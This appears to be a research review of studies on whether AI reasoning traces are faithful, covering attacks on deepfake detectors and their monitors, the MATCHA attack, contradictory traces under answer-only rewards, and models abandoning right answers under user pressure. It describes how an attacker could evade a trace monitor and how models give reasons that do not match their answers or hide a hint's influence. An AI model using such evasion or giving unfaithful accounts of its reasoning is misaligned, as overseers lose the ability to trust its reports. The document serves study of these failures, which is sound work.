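*Watching the wrong thing* tested monitors that look for signs of an attack in the internal activity of two conventional deepfake detectors, rather than in written reasons. Measured performance depended heavily on the choice of unattacked clips. For AASIST, a small detector, the best monitor ranked an attacked clip above an untouched one 98.7% of the time, but above a clip with harmless changes, such as MP3 compression or faint random noise, only 85.1% of the time. With an alarm threshold chosen on untouched clips, the monitor raised false alarms on 73% of the harmlessly altered ones. At a threshold that limited false alarms to 5%, it caught about 61% of attacks.

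The monitor for AASIST scored higher than the monitor for a larger detector against untouched clips (0.987 to 0.823) but lower against harmlessly altered clips (0.851 to 0.920).

Many of SARA's acoustic attacks, such as wind, coughing and changes in volume, also occur in ordinary phone calls. A classifier trained to separate these clips from studio recordings may have learned to detect noisy audio. A fairer test would count genuine and synthetic clips as clean if they contained everyday noise that didn't change the verdict.

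#### An attacker who knows about the classifier

The reported scores are for attacks designed only to change the verdict. In a TAPAS search, an attacker who knew about the trace classifier could accept a new word only if the detector outputs "real" and the trace classifier outputs "clean". With acoustic attacks, the attacker could try many random settings and keep one that leaves a confident verdict and a coherent trace.

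This requires the attacker to see the traces or imitate the classifier. Imitation may be practical, since Nguyen, Shi and colleagues predicted detectors' decisions on reworded clips with an F1 of 76.5%, using only 14 features such as clip length and reading difficulty. Having to avoid the alarm would also rule out some attacks that currently work, so the important figure is how many verdicts an attacker can still change without setting it off. The remaining attacks would be those that lead the model to give coherent reasons for the wrong answer, which are also the most likely to persuade a human reader.

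### Newer detectors that give reasons

The models in SARA were trained on invented explanations and on speech produced by software from 2019 or earlier. Several later detectors were designed to give their reasoning a firmer basis, using either sound measurements from separate software or reasons collected from people. Their developers have mostly tested them on new kinds of synthetic speech, not on deliberate attacks.

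*Audio Language Model for Deepfake Detection Grounded in Acoustic Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes CoLMbo-DF, a model that receives a genuine reference recording along with the clip under test. Software measures features of both, such as pitch and voice quality, and writes the values into the prompt. The model reasons about these values before giving its verdict. It reached 98.4% accuracy on ASVspoof 2019 but 50.0%, the same as guessing, on clips from two newer speech programs. A version with shorter explanations reached 95.1% on the newer clips after training on similar ones.

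This design makes claims about pitch easier to check, because a script can compare each one with the measured value, but it doesn't make the reasons faithful. Chen and colleagues trained the detector on explanations from a language model that they had given the right answer and told to write as if it didn't know. When they retrained the detector without the measurements, it gave every clip the same label, so the measurements mattered during training. If an attack changed the measured pitch or pauses, the altered values would enter the reasoning directly, but the effect on the reasoning traces remains untested.

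An experiment in *SEAR* (Wan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much false measurements could harm detection. The researchers gave an audio-language model measurements from the right recording, measurements from a different recording, or no measurements. Replacing the right measurements with the wrong ones raised the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and missed fakes are equally common) by 30.3 points on ASVspoof 2019 clips and 18.1 points on ASVspoof 2021 clips. The right measurements made the explanations more accurate but didn't reliably improve the verdicts, so misleading evidence can harm detection even in a model that makes poor use of good evidence.

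Wan and colleagues also tested six audio-language models without special training or measurements. Asked to pick the feature that most strongly suggested a fake, the models were right 11.8% to 24.3% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Yet their written explanations all scored 83% to 85% on an embedding-based measure of similarity to reference explanations. Because this measure barely distinguishes the models, it could also miss an attack that replaces true evidence with false evidence in the same style.

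In *Towards Robust Speech Deepfake Detection via Human-Inspired Reasoning*, Dvirniak, Kushnir and colleagues (2026) trained the detector HIR-SDD on human reasons instead. They collected 124,410 annotations from 37 people, covering 41,414 clips, and had a language model rewrite them as reasoning traces. They also trained HIR-SDD to detect added noise, gaps and changes in volume, so that its traces would describe the recording and not repeat phrases from training. This added training made the traces more varied but didn't significantly improve the verdicts. On 20,000 clips from ASVspoof 5, a newer test set, the best version with reasoning was right 93.6% of the time, and the best version without it 94.5%.

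Dvirniak and colleagues report that the detector still struggles with high-quality speech from programs not in its training data, and that it often describes such clips as genuine in its reasoning. Reworded scripts produced the same failure in SARA, a wrong verdict with reasons that support it, but here it occurs without an attacker.

Human reasons don't provide a single correct trace to compare with either, because annotators disagreed about whether a given reason applied, with kappa ranging from 0.05, barely above chance, to 0.56. If an attack changes "monotone" to "odd pauses" in a trace that still supports "fake", another listener might have given the new reason for the original clip.

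## When the answer stays right and the reasoning goes wrong

The attacks on deepfake detectors aimed to change the verdict, and any change in the reasoning was a side effect. Jiang and colleagues' method, MATCHA (Misaligned Answer and Thought CHAin), instead searches for small changes to a question that make a model's reasoning wrong but leave its answer right. It produced the balloon example, in which a model answered 16 and then gave reasoning that led to 18.

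### How the search works

The model sees a few worked examples and then a question. It gives its answer first and its reasoning second. The search tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

loss on the reasoning − *λ* × loss on the answer

Each loss measures how far the model's predictions for that part of the text move from its predictions for the original question. Subtracting the second loss penalises changes that disturb the answer, and *λ* adjusts for the different lengths of the two parts.

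MATCHA can alter a question's tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, or its embeddings, the vectors that represent the question inside the model. The token attack inserts random tokens amounting to 20% of the question's length, then spends five rounds replacing the most influential ones with more damaging ones. A second model rejects replacements that change the question's meaning. The altered questions can be typed into any model, and some also worked on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. The embedding attack shifts the vectors slightly without changing the wording, so an attacker needs access to the model's internals to use the result.

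### Three outcomes

The search uses only questions that the model answers correctly at first, and it can end in three ways:

- The answer and the reasoning both stay right. Jiang and colleagues call this share the *unattackable rate*.
- The answer stays right and the reasoning goes wrong. They call this the *success rate*.
- The answer goes wrong. This is what the attack success rate in earlier sections counts, so the two "success" rates measure different things.

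GSM8K is a test of 1,319 multi-step school mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B answered only 16.1% of them (about 212) correctly, because it had to answer before working through the steps. The table shows what happened to those questions under the token attack and under random insertion alone.

| | Answer and reasoning right | Answer right, reasoning wrong | Answer wrong | Wrong reasoning among surviving right answers |
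|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 49.1% | 10.0% | 40.9% | 17% |
| Full search | 39.0% | 14.7% | 46.3% | 27% |

The last column divides the second figure by the sum of the first two. For the full search, that is 14.7 ÷ 53.7, or 27% (about 31 of the 114 answers that stayed right). A reader deciding whether to trust the explanation for a right answer needs the 27%, because the 14.7% is a share of all questions, including those where the attack made the answer wrong.

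The choice of denominator changes the ranking of models. These are the results of the same token attack on GSM8K for all five:

| Model | Right before the attack | Answer right, reasoning wrong | Answer wrong | Wrong reasoning among surviving right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.1% | 14.7% | 46.3% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 11.4% | 17.9% | 59.6% | 44% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 9.9% | 12.3% | 73.9% | 47% |
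| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.8% | 4.0% | 57.5% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 22.5% | 9.1% | 62.6% | 24% |

Zephyr has a lower success rate than Llama, but nearly half of its surviving answers came with wrong reasoning. The attack destroyed so many of its answers that few were left to count. (Only about 34 survived, so the 47% is imprecise.)

### How much the search adds to random tokens

Random insertion is also the first stage of MATCHA, so the difference between the two rows for Llama shows roughly the effect of the five further rounds. Those rounds raised the share of right answers with wrong reasoning by 4.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 5.4 points. More than half of the added damage was therefore to the answer, which the search was supposed to protect. Removing the answer term from the objective lowered the success rate from 14.7% to 13.0%, a gap smaller than the reported uncertainty.

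Even the 4.7 points may not all be real, because the full search adds up to five more checks in which the judge could reject sound reasoning by mistake. A 2% error rate on those checks would be enough to produce the whole gain. That rate is plausible, since the judge disagreed with people on 12% of GSM8K traces.

The comparison also needs a row for unaltered questions. Jiang and colleagues report no rerun baseline, and they don't say how often the judge rejects the reasoning behind right answers to unaltered questions. The search checks that the first answer is right but doesn't check the first trace. If a model guesses the right answer and then fails to derive it, the result could therefore count as a successful attack. Llama's accuracy was 16%, so some of its right answers may well have been guesses.

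Guessing is a bigger problem in StrategyQA, because its commonsense questions have yes-or-no answers and a model reduced to nonsense still has an even chance of keeping the right one. In one published example of a successful attack, Llama-3-8B correctly answered "no" when asked whether Woody Allen awaits the Second Coming, then repeated "is a joke" over and over. The embedding attack had its highest success rate on this test, 33.1% for DeepSeek-R1-7B. Jiang and colleagues conclude that commonsense and multi-step questions are more fragile than one-step arithmetic. The token attacks support this, with average success rates of 13.5% and 11.6% on those questions and 5.8% on one-step arithmetic. The embedding attack results are harder to compare across tests, because the researchers used a different attack strength for each test and chose it partly for its success rate.

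### What counts as wrong reasoning

In one example in the judge's instructions, a model correctly works out that Mary added 10 roses, then starts counting "1 2 3 4" and so on, and its reasoning is marked as wrong. The 14.7% therefore includes both false steps and sound solutions followed by nonsense, and only the false steps would mislead a student checking the working.

The 256-token limit may also have cut some traces short. The published trace for the balloon example ends with a statement that the total of 18 doesn't match the earlier 16, and a plan to check the question again. Someone reading it would at least see that something was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 models often correct themselves at length, so a higher limit might have let the model fix some of its failures.

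In two of the eleven successes listed in the paper's appendix, the model's answer is wrong. In one, Alyssa gives away 7 puppies and has 5 left. The model answers 15, then correctly calculates 12 several times, which is the opposite of the failure MATCHA is meant to find. In the other, the average of three 4-inch heels and three 2-inch heels is 3 inches, and the model answers 3.2. We can't estimate an error rate from eleven hand-picked examples, but the automatic check on answers evidently accepted some wrong ones.

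### Whether the questions keep their meaning

The balloon question is still reasonably clear after the attack. The inserted fragment "amps-bal" looks a little like a name, but the question mentions no balloons belonging to it, so a careful reader would still answer 16.

Other examples are less fair. One attack turns "48 doughnuts" into "4 preferred8 doughnuts", and another turns "$10.22" into "$10.2 SIG 2", so a reader can't be sure what the original numbers were. In the heels question, the attack adds "twelve blond" before "4 inch heels", and the model then reasons about twelve blondes. Human checkers found that most altered questions kept their meaning, but successful attacks may be more likely than average to have damaged the question. Checking only the successful attacks would settle this.

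### Answering before reasoning

The design is unusual in that the model answers before it gives its reasoning. Jiang and colleagues argue that this order isolates the reasoning, because when a model reasons first, damage to the reasoning tends to spread to the answer and the two effects become hard to separate. They add that people often ask a model to explain a decision it has already made.

Both points are reasonable, but the design limits what the results can show. The paper's central hypothesis is that right answers often hide after-the-fact justifications that had no part in producing them. In this experiment, the answer already exists when the reasoning begins, so every trace is an after-the-fact justification. The results show that such justifications are fragile, but they can't show that a model that reasons first would reach its answer independently of its reasoning.

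The models are also old. Llama-3-8B dates from 2024, the judge is GPT-3.5-turbo, and nobody seems to have directly replicated the result on current models. The nearest newer evidence comes from broader tests of altered prompts. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that such prompts significantly lowered a judge's ratings of the reasoning, and that right answers tended to come with better reasoning. So small changes can still make reasoning worse in newer tests, but the answer often goes wrong too. *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) found that small reasoning models looked robust on the surface when questions were reworded or shuffled, while their "semantic consistency" was only about 0.3 to 0.37. That figure is hard to interpret without a score for reruns of the unaltered questions.

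### Right answers with opposite reasons

Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence about models that reason before answering. They tested models on questions about pictures, such as how many chairs are in a room or which of two objects is closer to the camera. Their five main models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other teams had trained further with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many attempts and learns from the ones that score well.

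They misled the models in two ways. A *wrong caption* puts a false sentence before the question, such as "This is an image with five chairs" when there are three. A *wrong start* puts the false claim at the beginning of the model's trace, which the model then continues. Both reduced accuracy substantially. An empty caption ("This is an image") hardly changed accuracy, and a correct caption raised it, so the models were reacting to the content of the added text and not merely to its presence.

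Many answers still stayed right, but some of their traces argued for the opposite. In one example, the model SpaceR had to say where the yellow apples were in a picture. The planted start of the trace placed them at the top. SpaceR continued from there, adding that the red apples were in the other boxes, and concluded that the yellow ones were at the top. It then correctly answered "bottom right".

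Since the researchers wrote the first lines of that trace, one could argue that the false reasoning was theirs. The captions rule out this explanation, because there the model writes the whole trace. Given a caption that wrongly placed some shelves in front of some books, followed by a warning that the caption might be mistaken, the model ViGoRL-Spatial argued at length that the shelves were closer. It cited their size, their detail and their shadows. Its answer was "books", which was right. Under wrong captions, right answers with contradictory traces made up roughly 10% to 15% of all responses, and wrong starts produced more. (The judge reported slightly more contradictions than people did.)

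The attack doesn't cause all of this. The models whose answers held up best also contradicted themselves most, even on clean questions, probably because many of their answers never depended on the trace. When Zhao and colleagues suppressed the reasoning on clean questions, accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points in 23 of 25 comparisons and rose by 5 and 6 points in the other two.

SpaceR's confidence supports the same conclusion. In pairs of questions where one answer survived a wrong start and the other didn't, SpaceR had given the right option a higher probability on the clean version of the surviving question about 95% of the time. The model's initial reading of the picture largely determined whether the planted reasoning changed its answer. For Vision-R1, the figure was 64%, and that model tended to follow the planted reasoning to a wrong but consistent answer. Robust answers and coherent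 traces can therefore conflict, because a model that keeps the right answer after a false trace contradicts its own stated reasoning.

The answer isn't independent of the trace in every task. When SpaceR had to draw a box around an object, a wrong start to the trace reduced the overlap with the correct box by 80%.

They also added an "I'm not sure" option to test whether the models were confused and forced to guess. Models chose it in fewer than 13% of cases on average, whatever the prompt, and accuracy mostly fell.

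### Open and closed models

Zhao and colleagues ran the same tests on four closed models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models lost less accuracy, and their traces agreed with their answers much more often. The traces often noted that the caption and the picture disagreed, although the models didn't always resolve the conflict sensibly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that a picture contained two cats, it worked out that one was a reflection and correctly answered one. When it was told that another picture contained no bananas, it correctly counted four in its trace but wrongly answered zero, because it decided that the question was a test of following premises.

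The comparison is imperfect because the researchers couldn't plant text in a closed model's trace. They instead instructed the model to begin with the false claim, and a model may treat an instruction differently from its own words. They also left out responses that contained no answer. More importantly, these models generate hidden reasoning before they write anything visible. The trace that the judge read may have been written after the answer was settled, which would make agreement between the two more likely. The higher agreement helps readers who want a coherent explanation, but it doesn't show that the visible reasoning produced the answer.

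### Training that rewards only the answer

To find out where the contradictions come from, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested it at intervals. The model earned a full reward for a right answer in the required format, whatever its reasoning said. As training went on, accuracy rose while agreement between trace and answer generally fell, even on clean questions. This can happen because a trace that contradicts a right answer earns the same reward as one that supports it, so nothing in the training discourages the contradiction. The size of the effect is uncertain because results varied widely between repeated training runs, sometimes by more than they varied between choices of training data.

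Two other teams found the same tendency. Cao and colleagues followed four models through training and found that contradictions between the reasoning trace and the answer persisted and often became more common. When the two disagreed, the answer was more often right, as expected if training rewards only the answer.

Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, studied models that read a request, such as one for something to hold soapy water, and draw a box around a suitable object. They rewarded one model only for the position of the box. Of the 539 boxes that this training newly corrected, 85 (15.8%) had the wrong object label, compared with 6.5% of correct boxes before training. That comparison exaggerates the change because the newly corrected boxes came from questions the model had previously failed. Among all correct boxes, the share with a wrong label rose from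 6.5% to 7.9%, a small but statistically reliable increase. The label is also only a proxy for the reasoning, because nobody judged the traces themselves.

### Attempts to repair the training

Zhao and colleagues first tried showing the model misleading text during training. Four in ten training questions came with a planted caption or start, half of them true and half false, so that the model couldn't learn to distrust all planted text. This brought accuracy under wrong captions close to its normal level, and the model often ignored the caption and described the picture afresh. The training helped less with wrong starts, and agreement between trace and answer still gradually declined.

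Next they gave credit for a right answer only if a judge found that the trace agreed with it. Agreement held up, but the model now leaned too heavily on misleading text. (The judge that gave the reward and the judge that measured the result were both Qwen3 models, so part of the improvement may be the model learning what that judge accepts.)

Combining the two remedies made training unstable, although it should have fixed both problems. The model learned to copy planted captions, because copying a true one is enough to earn the full reward: the answer is right and the trace agrees. Shown a picture of carrot sticks with a caption about celery sticks, it repeated the caption as its entire reasoning and answered "celery sticks". The model trained on misleading text alone described the picture and answered correctly. In another case, the model trained with both remedies answered "right" to a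 yes-or-no question.

Later methods have raised agreement without this collapse, though their published results cover only clean inputs. Sun, Kao and colleagues reward a trace according to how probable it makes the correct answer, and add a reward when the model's own box is also good. On ordinary requests, the share of responses with both the right box and the right label rose from 61.4% to 63.7%. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) treats consistency and the picture's support for the reasoning as constraints on training. It reports that, on seven sets of spatial questions, contradictions fell from 26.1% to 1.7% and accuracy rose by 2%. It is unknown whether these models would withstand a false caption, the test that the combined remedy failed.

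Cao and colleagues use a small classifier to reward consistency. They calculate the effect of this reward separately from that of the accuracy reward so that neither dominates. Adding the two rewards together led to fewer contradictions on one spatial test (1.2% of responses, against 7.4% with separate rewards), but accuracy was about 2 points lower.

On visual puzzles, their separate rewards reduced right answers with inconsistent reasoning from 12.9% of responses to 2.9%, and accuracy hardly changed. But the share of wrong answers that clashed with their reasoning also fell, from about 15% to 4%, so a reader looking for contradictions would catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

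## When the reasoning stays right and the answer goes wrong

A model can also reason correctly and then give a wrong answer. Li and colleagues found many such cases by disputing correct answers. In one, Qwen3-32B had chosen option C, that tonsillar tissue is commonly found between two folds at the back of the mouth. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model went through the options again in its trace and concluded "The answer is C." It then told the user that the answer was D, "at all three sites".

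### Eight rounds of objections

Each conversation starts with a question, followed by eight rounds that each consist of an objection and the same question again. The model sees the whole conversation so far. Some objections only express doubt ("I do not think so. Think again."). Others insult the model, call it a disappointment, or appeal to experts or the majority. Two name a wrong answer, one as a suggestion and the other as if the model had already agreed to it. None includes evidence, and their order is random for each question.

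For every round, the researchers recorded whether the answer was right and whether the trace concluded the right answer. (The second label comes from the judge that they checked against GPT-4o.) A *flip* is a change from a right answer to a wrong one. Their main measure looks at the first flip in each conversation:

share with a right trace = first flips whose trace still concludes the right answer ÷ all first flips

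They used 700 questions from each of three test sets: MT-Consistency (general knowledge, four options), MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions, up to ten options) and GSM8K. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, which has a switch for turning its reasoning on and off:

| Questions | Reasoning | Flip rate | First flips counted | Share with a right trace | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | On | 12.0% | 67 | 50.7% | 39% to 62% |
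| MT-Consistency | Off | 30.1% | 179 | 12.8% | 9% to 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5% | 40 | 50.0% | 35% to 65% |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 82 | 14.6% | 9% to 24% |
| GSM8K | On | 4.3% | 25 | 32.0% | 17% to 52% |

The effect doesn't depend on a multiple-choice format. When the model answered MT-Consistency questions in its own words, without options, the share was 55.1%, although the flip rate doubled to 25.4%.

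Li and colleagues argue that the GSM8K figure is lower because the answer to a calculation is its last step, which leaves little room for the reasoning and the answer to differ. This is plausible, but the 32% is 8 cases out of 25, its interval includes 50%, and there was no run with reasoning off for comparison.

### Did reasoning cause the mismatch?

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer, because the same model on the same questions behaved so differently with reasoning on. Flipping the switch is a proper experiment. The trouble is that the measure covers only conversations with a flip, and reasoning more than halved the number of those. The counts behind the percentages are more informative:

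| First flips | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency, trace right | 34 | 23 |
| MT-Consistency, trace not right | 33 | 156 |
| MMLU-Pro, trace right | 20 | 12 |
| MMLU-Pro, trace not right | 20 | 70 |

On MT-Consistency, flips where the trace also went wrong fell from 156 to 33. Flips with a right trace rose from 23 to 34, which is small enough to be due to chance. Even if they had stayed at 23, their share of all flips would have risen from 13% to 41%. So reasoning clearly prevented many flips where the trace also went wrong, but it may or may not have produced extra wrong answers with right traces.

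A better test would use the questions the model first answered correctly in both modes. For each question, it would record whether the answer stayed the same, changed with a correct reasoning trace, or changed with an incorrect one. This is possible because Li and colleagues have released the conversations.

When reasoning was off, the model had no separate thinking text, so the judge presumably read the ordinary response, which contains both the explanation and the answer. If the text given to the judge included the stated answer, the judge would rarely have found a different conclusion in it.

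Unfinished answers can also distort this kind of comparison. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) therefore compares reasoning on and off only where both modes yield readable answers at similar rates. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a 1,024-token limit cut off the model's thinking in 31 runs. Those runs had no answer to count as wrong, so reasoning seemed to reduce errors. The advantage vanished when the researchers raised the limit to 4,096. The MMLU-Pro counts above need a similar check. If 40 flips are 17.5% of the initially right answers, the counts include only about 229 such answers from 700 questions. Either Qwen3-32B initially got about a third of the questions right, or the counts leave out many conversations.

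Finally, the design has no neutral conversations in which the user just repeats the question, so some of the flips may be ordinary variation between runs. *Not One Belief* (2026), which did include plain repeats, reports that objections without content turned right answers wrong, while neither objections nor repeats corrected wrong ones.

### Other models give conflicting results

In separate runs with five sizes of Qwen3, the share of flips in which the trace stayed right was higher with reasoning on at every size. The gap ranged from 14 points for the smallest model (51% against 37%, with overlapping intervals) to 67 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. With reasoning on, the share for Qwen3-32B was 69% in these runs, compared with 51% in the others. These runs used a fixed order of objections and a different judge, so such choices can apparently change the measure by almost 20 points.

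Li and colleagues also tested two models from other developers, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B. GPT-OSS-20B writes its reasoning in a separate channel. For Gemma-4-31B, they turned off the built-in thinking and told the model to reason in the visible response.

| Model | MT-Consistency, flips with a right trace | MMLU-Pro, flips with a right trace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12 of 14 | 9 of 17 |
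| Gemma-4-31B | 4 of 21 | 2 of 9 |

They infer that the mismatch depends on having a separate reasoning channel, but the counts are tiny, as they acknowledge, and the two models differ in many other ways. Running Gemma with thinking turned on would test this much more directly.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against a widespread effect. Five commercial and open models answered questions about pictures while a user asserted a wrong answer. For every model, at most 0.5% of responses combined uncorrupted reasoning with the user's wrong answer. Of all wrong answers, including those the user hadn't suggested, at most about 9% came with reasoning that the judges considered uncorrupted. The corresponding figure for Qwen3-32B is around 50%.

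The judges may explain part of that difference. Li and colleagues gave their judge only the trace and asked which option it settled on. Islam and colleagues gave their judges the right answer, the user's claim and the model's final answer, and asked whether the claim had corrupted the reasoning. A trace that wavers and then settles on the right option could count as right under the first instructions and corrupted under the second. Seeing the wrong final answer may also make a judge more likely to find fault with the reasoning. Nobody has yet run both kinds of judge on the same traces.

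Another experiment by Islam and colleagues shows that a correct reasoning trace does not always prevent a wrong answer. They took cases where a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure they tried, and replaced its reasoning with the correct trace it had written without pressure. They left the user's claim in place, and the model then wrote only the answer.

| Questions | Wrong answers | Corrected by restoring the right trace |
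|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics with figures | 144 | 79.2% |
| Yes-or-no questions about pathology images | 102 | 31.4% |

On the mathematics questions, where the answer takes several steps to derive, the model mostly followed the trace. On the pathology questions, more than two-thirds of the answers stayed wrong even when the model had a correct trace to follow. These cases were the hardest to correct, so the figures don't apply to all wrong answers, but they suggest that whether the model follows a correct trace depends heavily on the kind of question.

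In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested ten open vision models on pictures, charts and mathematics problems that each model could solve unaided. They began the model's own thinking with one false statement about the picture. The model settled on the right answer and then gave the planted wrong one in just 22 of 24,451 traces. The reverse was far more common. Of the 2,914 traces in which the model settled on the wrong answer, 742 (25%) still ended with the right one.

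No user was pressing these models for a different answer, which may be why correct reasoning traces held up so well. Moving the same false sentence from the model's thinking to the user's message had opposite effects on different models, so resistance to one source of error is a poor guide to resistance to the other. On questions about everyday scenes, Kimi-VL-A3B answered correctly 17% of the time when the claim was in its thinking and 64% when it came from the user. Gemma-4-26B's accuracy fell from 84% to 37% with the same change.

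### The right letter was the most probable next token

To find where the answer went wrong, Li and colleagues took Qwen3-32B's trace, added a short opening for an answer, and measured how probable each option letter was as the next token. When the trace was right but the model had given a wrong letter in the conversation, the right letter was still the most probable one in 84% of cases.

| Trace | Answer in the conversation | Cases | Right letter most probable | Average probability of the right letter |
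|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 200 | 98.0% | 0.96 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | 83.8% | 0.82 |
| Wrong | Right | 197 | 1.5% | 0.05 |

They conclude that the model had the right answer ready and something overrode it at the last moment. The bottom row suggests a simpler reading, that the probabilities match the trace whatever the model goes on to answer. In that row the model answered correctly, yet the test almost always favoured a wrong letter. The test is therefore another way to judge what the trace concludes, which makes it good support for the labels but poor evidence about how the wrong answer came about.

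The puzzle arises because the model has to produce a letter at once in the test, whereas in the conversation it writes a response after its thinking, and that response can contain new reasoning. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, a model settles on the false answer in its thinking, then inspects the picture again in its response and answers correctly. New reasoning in the response could also lead a model from a right conclusion to a wrong answer.

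Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, turned this difference into a score. They edited the conclusion of a trace, then had the model answer twice, once immediately and once with room to explain:

reliance on the trace = 1 if both answers are the same, and 0 otherwise

In tests on six open models, the response often added reasoning that was not in the trace, and the final answer often differed from the trace's conclusion. Applying this comparison to the disputed answers would show whether the model gives the wrong letter only when it can write out a response.

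Ordinary chat models show a similar mismatch without any thinking text. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable first letter with the option the model chose in its written response. On a standard knowledge test, the two differed in 51.4% of cases for Llama2-7b and 9.0% for Mixtral, even though the models were instructed to answer with a single letter.

Li and colleagues repeated their test with four different openings, including one that the model generated itself. The right letter ranked first in 84% to 91% of cases with each opening, so the result doesn't depend on one opening's wording. But this doesn't explain the original responses. To find where the right letter stopped ranking first, someone would have to measure its probability at each point in the response that the model actually wrote.

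Some of the wrong letters may also be due to chance. If a model samples its words according to their probabilities, it will still choose something else 4% of the time when the right letter has a probability of 0.96, and a study that selects wrong answers will include those cases. Generating the response several times from the same trace would show how many of the errors recur.

Li and colleagues prefer the explanation that the model attends to a wrong letter suggested by the user. They say the harm concentrates in rounds 6 and 7, where the user names a wrong answer. But the order of objections was random, so those rounds contained no more suggestions than the others. They probably mean the sixth and seventh objections on their list. Either way, a suggested letter can't explain the tonsil example, because the user had only asked "Are you sure?"

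### Why rewriting the answer did harm

If the trace is right and the answer is wrong, an obvious repair is to change the answer to match the trace. Li and colleagues tried this by making the model rewrite its answer to fit the trace's conclusion whenever the judge found that the two disagreed.

| Questions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong | Change in final accuracy | Change in flip rate |
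|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | 13% of rewrites | 56% of rewrites | −2.6 points | +11.2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 19% of rewrites | 35% of rewrites | −1.7 points | +9.3 points |
| GSM8K | Not reported | 0% | +0.1 points | −0.9 points |

Their explanation is that a trace written under pressure mentions both the right option and the user's wrong one, and the rewritten answer often picks up the wrong one. This could be why there were so few corrections. It isn't needed to explain the harm. A rewrite can only spoil an answer that was right to begin with, and if a right answer disagreed with the trace, the trace was wrong. On MT-Consistency, then, at least 56% of the rewrites replaced a right answer because of a wrong trace, or a trace that the judge had misread. (This assumes that the researchers compared each answer with its own rewrite, not with a separate conversation that had no repair.)

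The repair can't avoid this, because it has no access to the right answer and acts on every disagreement. Li and colleagues cite the check with GPT-4o as evidence that the repair didn't act in the wrong places, but that check left out traces labelled wrong that came with right answers, which is the combination that causes harm. Such cases may be common. The probability test included 197 of them and only 80 of the opposite kind, although this may just reflect how the researchers drew the sample.

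Changing the answer to match the trace helps only if the trace is right more often than the answer when the two disagree. Cao and colleagues found the opposite in their models that reason about pictures. When the trace and answer disagree, it is better to check the question again than to trust the trace automatically.

### How nine reasoning models held up

The same three researchers had already run a broader test that scored only the answers. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) raised eight similar objections to nine models' correct answers to MT-Consistency questions. The models were at or near the frontier at the start of 2026.

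| Model | Initially right, of 700 | Flipped at least once | Average accuracy over the eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 6% | 98.9% |
| Grok-3 | 597 | 7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 13% | 96.3% |
| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 14% | 97.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 640 | 16% | 96.5% |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 20% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 40% | 89.9% |
| Claude-4.5 | 664 | 52% | 86.3% |

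Claude-4.5 had the best initial score and flipped from right to wrong answers most often. In every model, the most common pattern was to give wrong answers for two or more rounds and then return to the right one, so a test that scored only the last round would miss many of these flips.

Eight of the nine models, all except Claude-4.5, were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model without this kind of reasoning, on a score that gives early rounds the most weight. Since GPT-4o differs from the others in many ways besides reasoning, the experiment with Qwen3-32B's switch is better evidence that reasoning helps a model keep its answer.

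Naming a specific wrong answer ("I think the answer should be B") was the most or second most effective objection against every model. Yet the researchers call giving in to such suggestions the rarest kind of failure, with 155 cases, and say that "self-doubt" and "social conformity" account for half of all failures. These categories mostly follow the type of objection, and some cover more objections than others. Self-doubt covers two objections and has 338 cases, or 169 each, while social conformity covers three and has 337, or about 112 each. Suggesting an answer is a single objection, so its 155 cases make it one of the more dangerous kinds.

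#### A defence based on confidence

Adding a confidence score to each earlier answer in the conversation had helped ordinary chat models, but it didn't help GPT-5.1. Average accuracy was 98.5% without scores, 98.3% with scores calculated from the answer and 98.9% with random numbers as scores. The paper suggests why random scores might work better. But GPT-5.1 had also averaged 98.9% in the main experiment, which used no scores, so the apparent benefit is no larger than the difference between two runs without scores.

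The researchers blame the failure on overconfidence caused by long reasoning, because the scores clustered around 93.5% and hardly predicted whether an answer was right. The formula itself explains at least some of the clustering. It averages over the five tokens in "The correct answer: X":

confidence = (product of the five token probabilities)^(1/5)

The first four tokens are a fixed phrase that the model is almost certain to write. If their probabilities are 1 and the letter's is 0.5, the confidence is 0.5^(1/5), or 87%. A score of 93.5% corresponds to a letter probability of about 71%. Using the letter's probability alone would be a fairer test of whether these models are overconfident.

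### Influences that appear in the thinking but not in the response

A response can also give the same answer as the thinking but leave out the reason for it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, returned to the hint experiments and analyzed 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. Young sorted the cases by where words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked", appeared.

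| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and response | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Response only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

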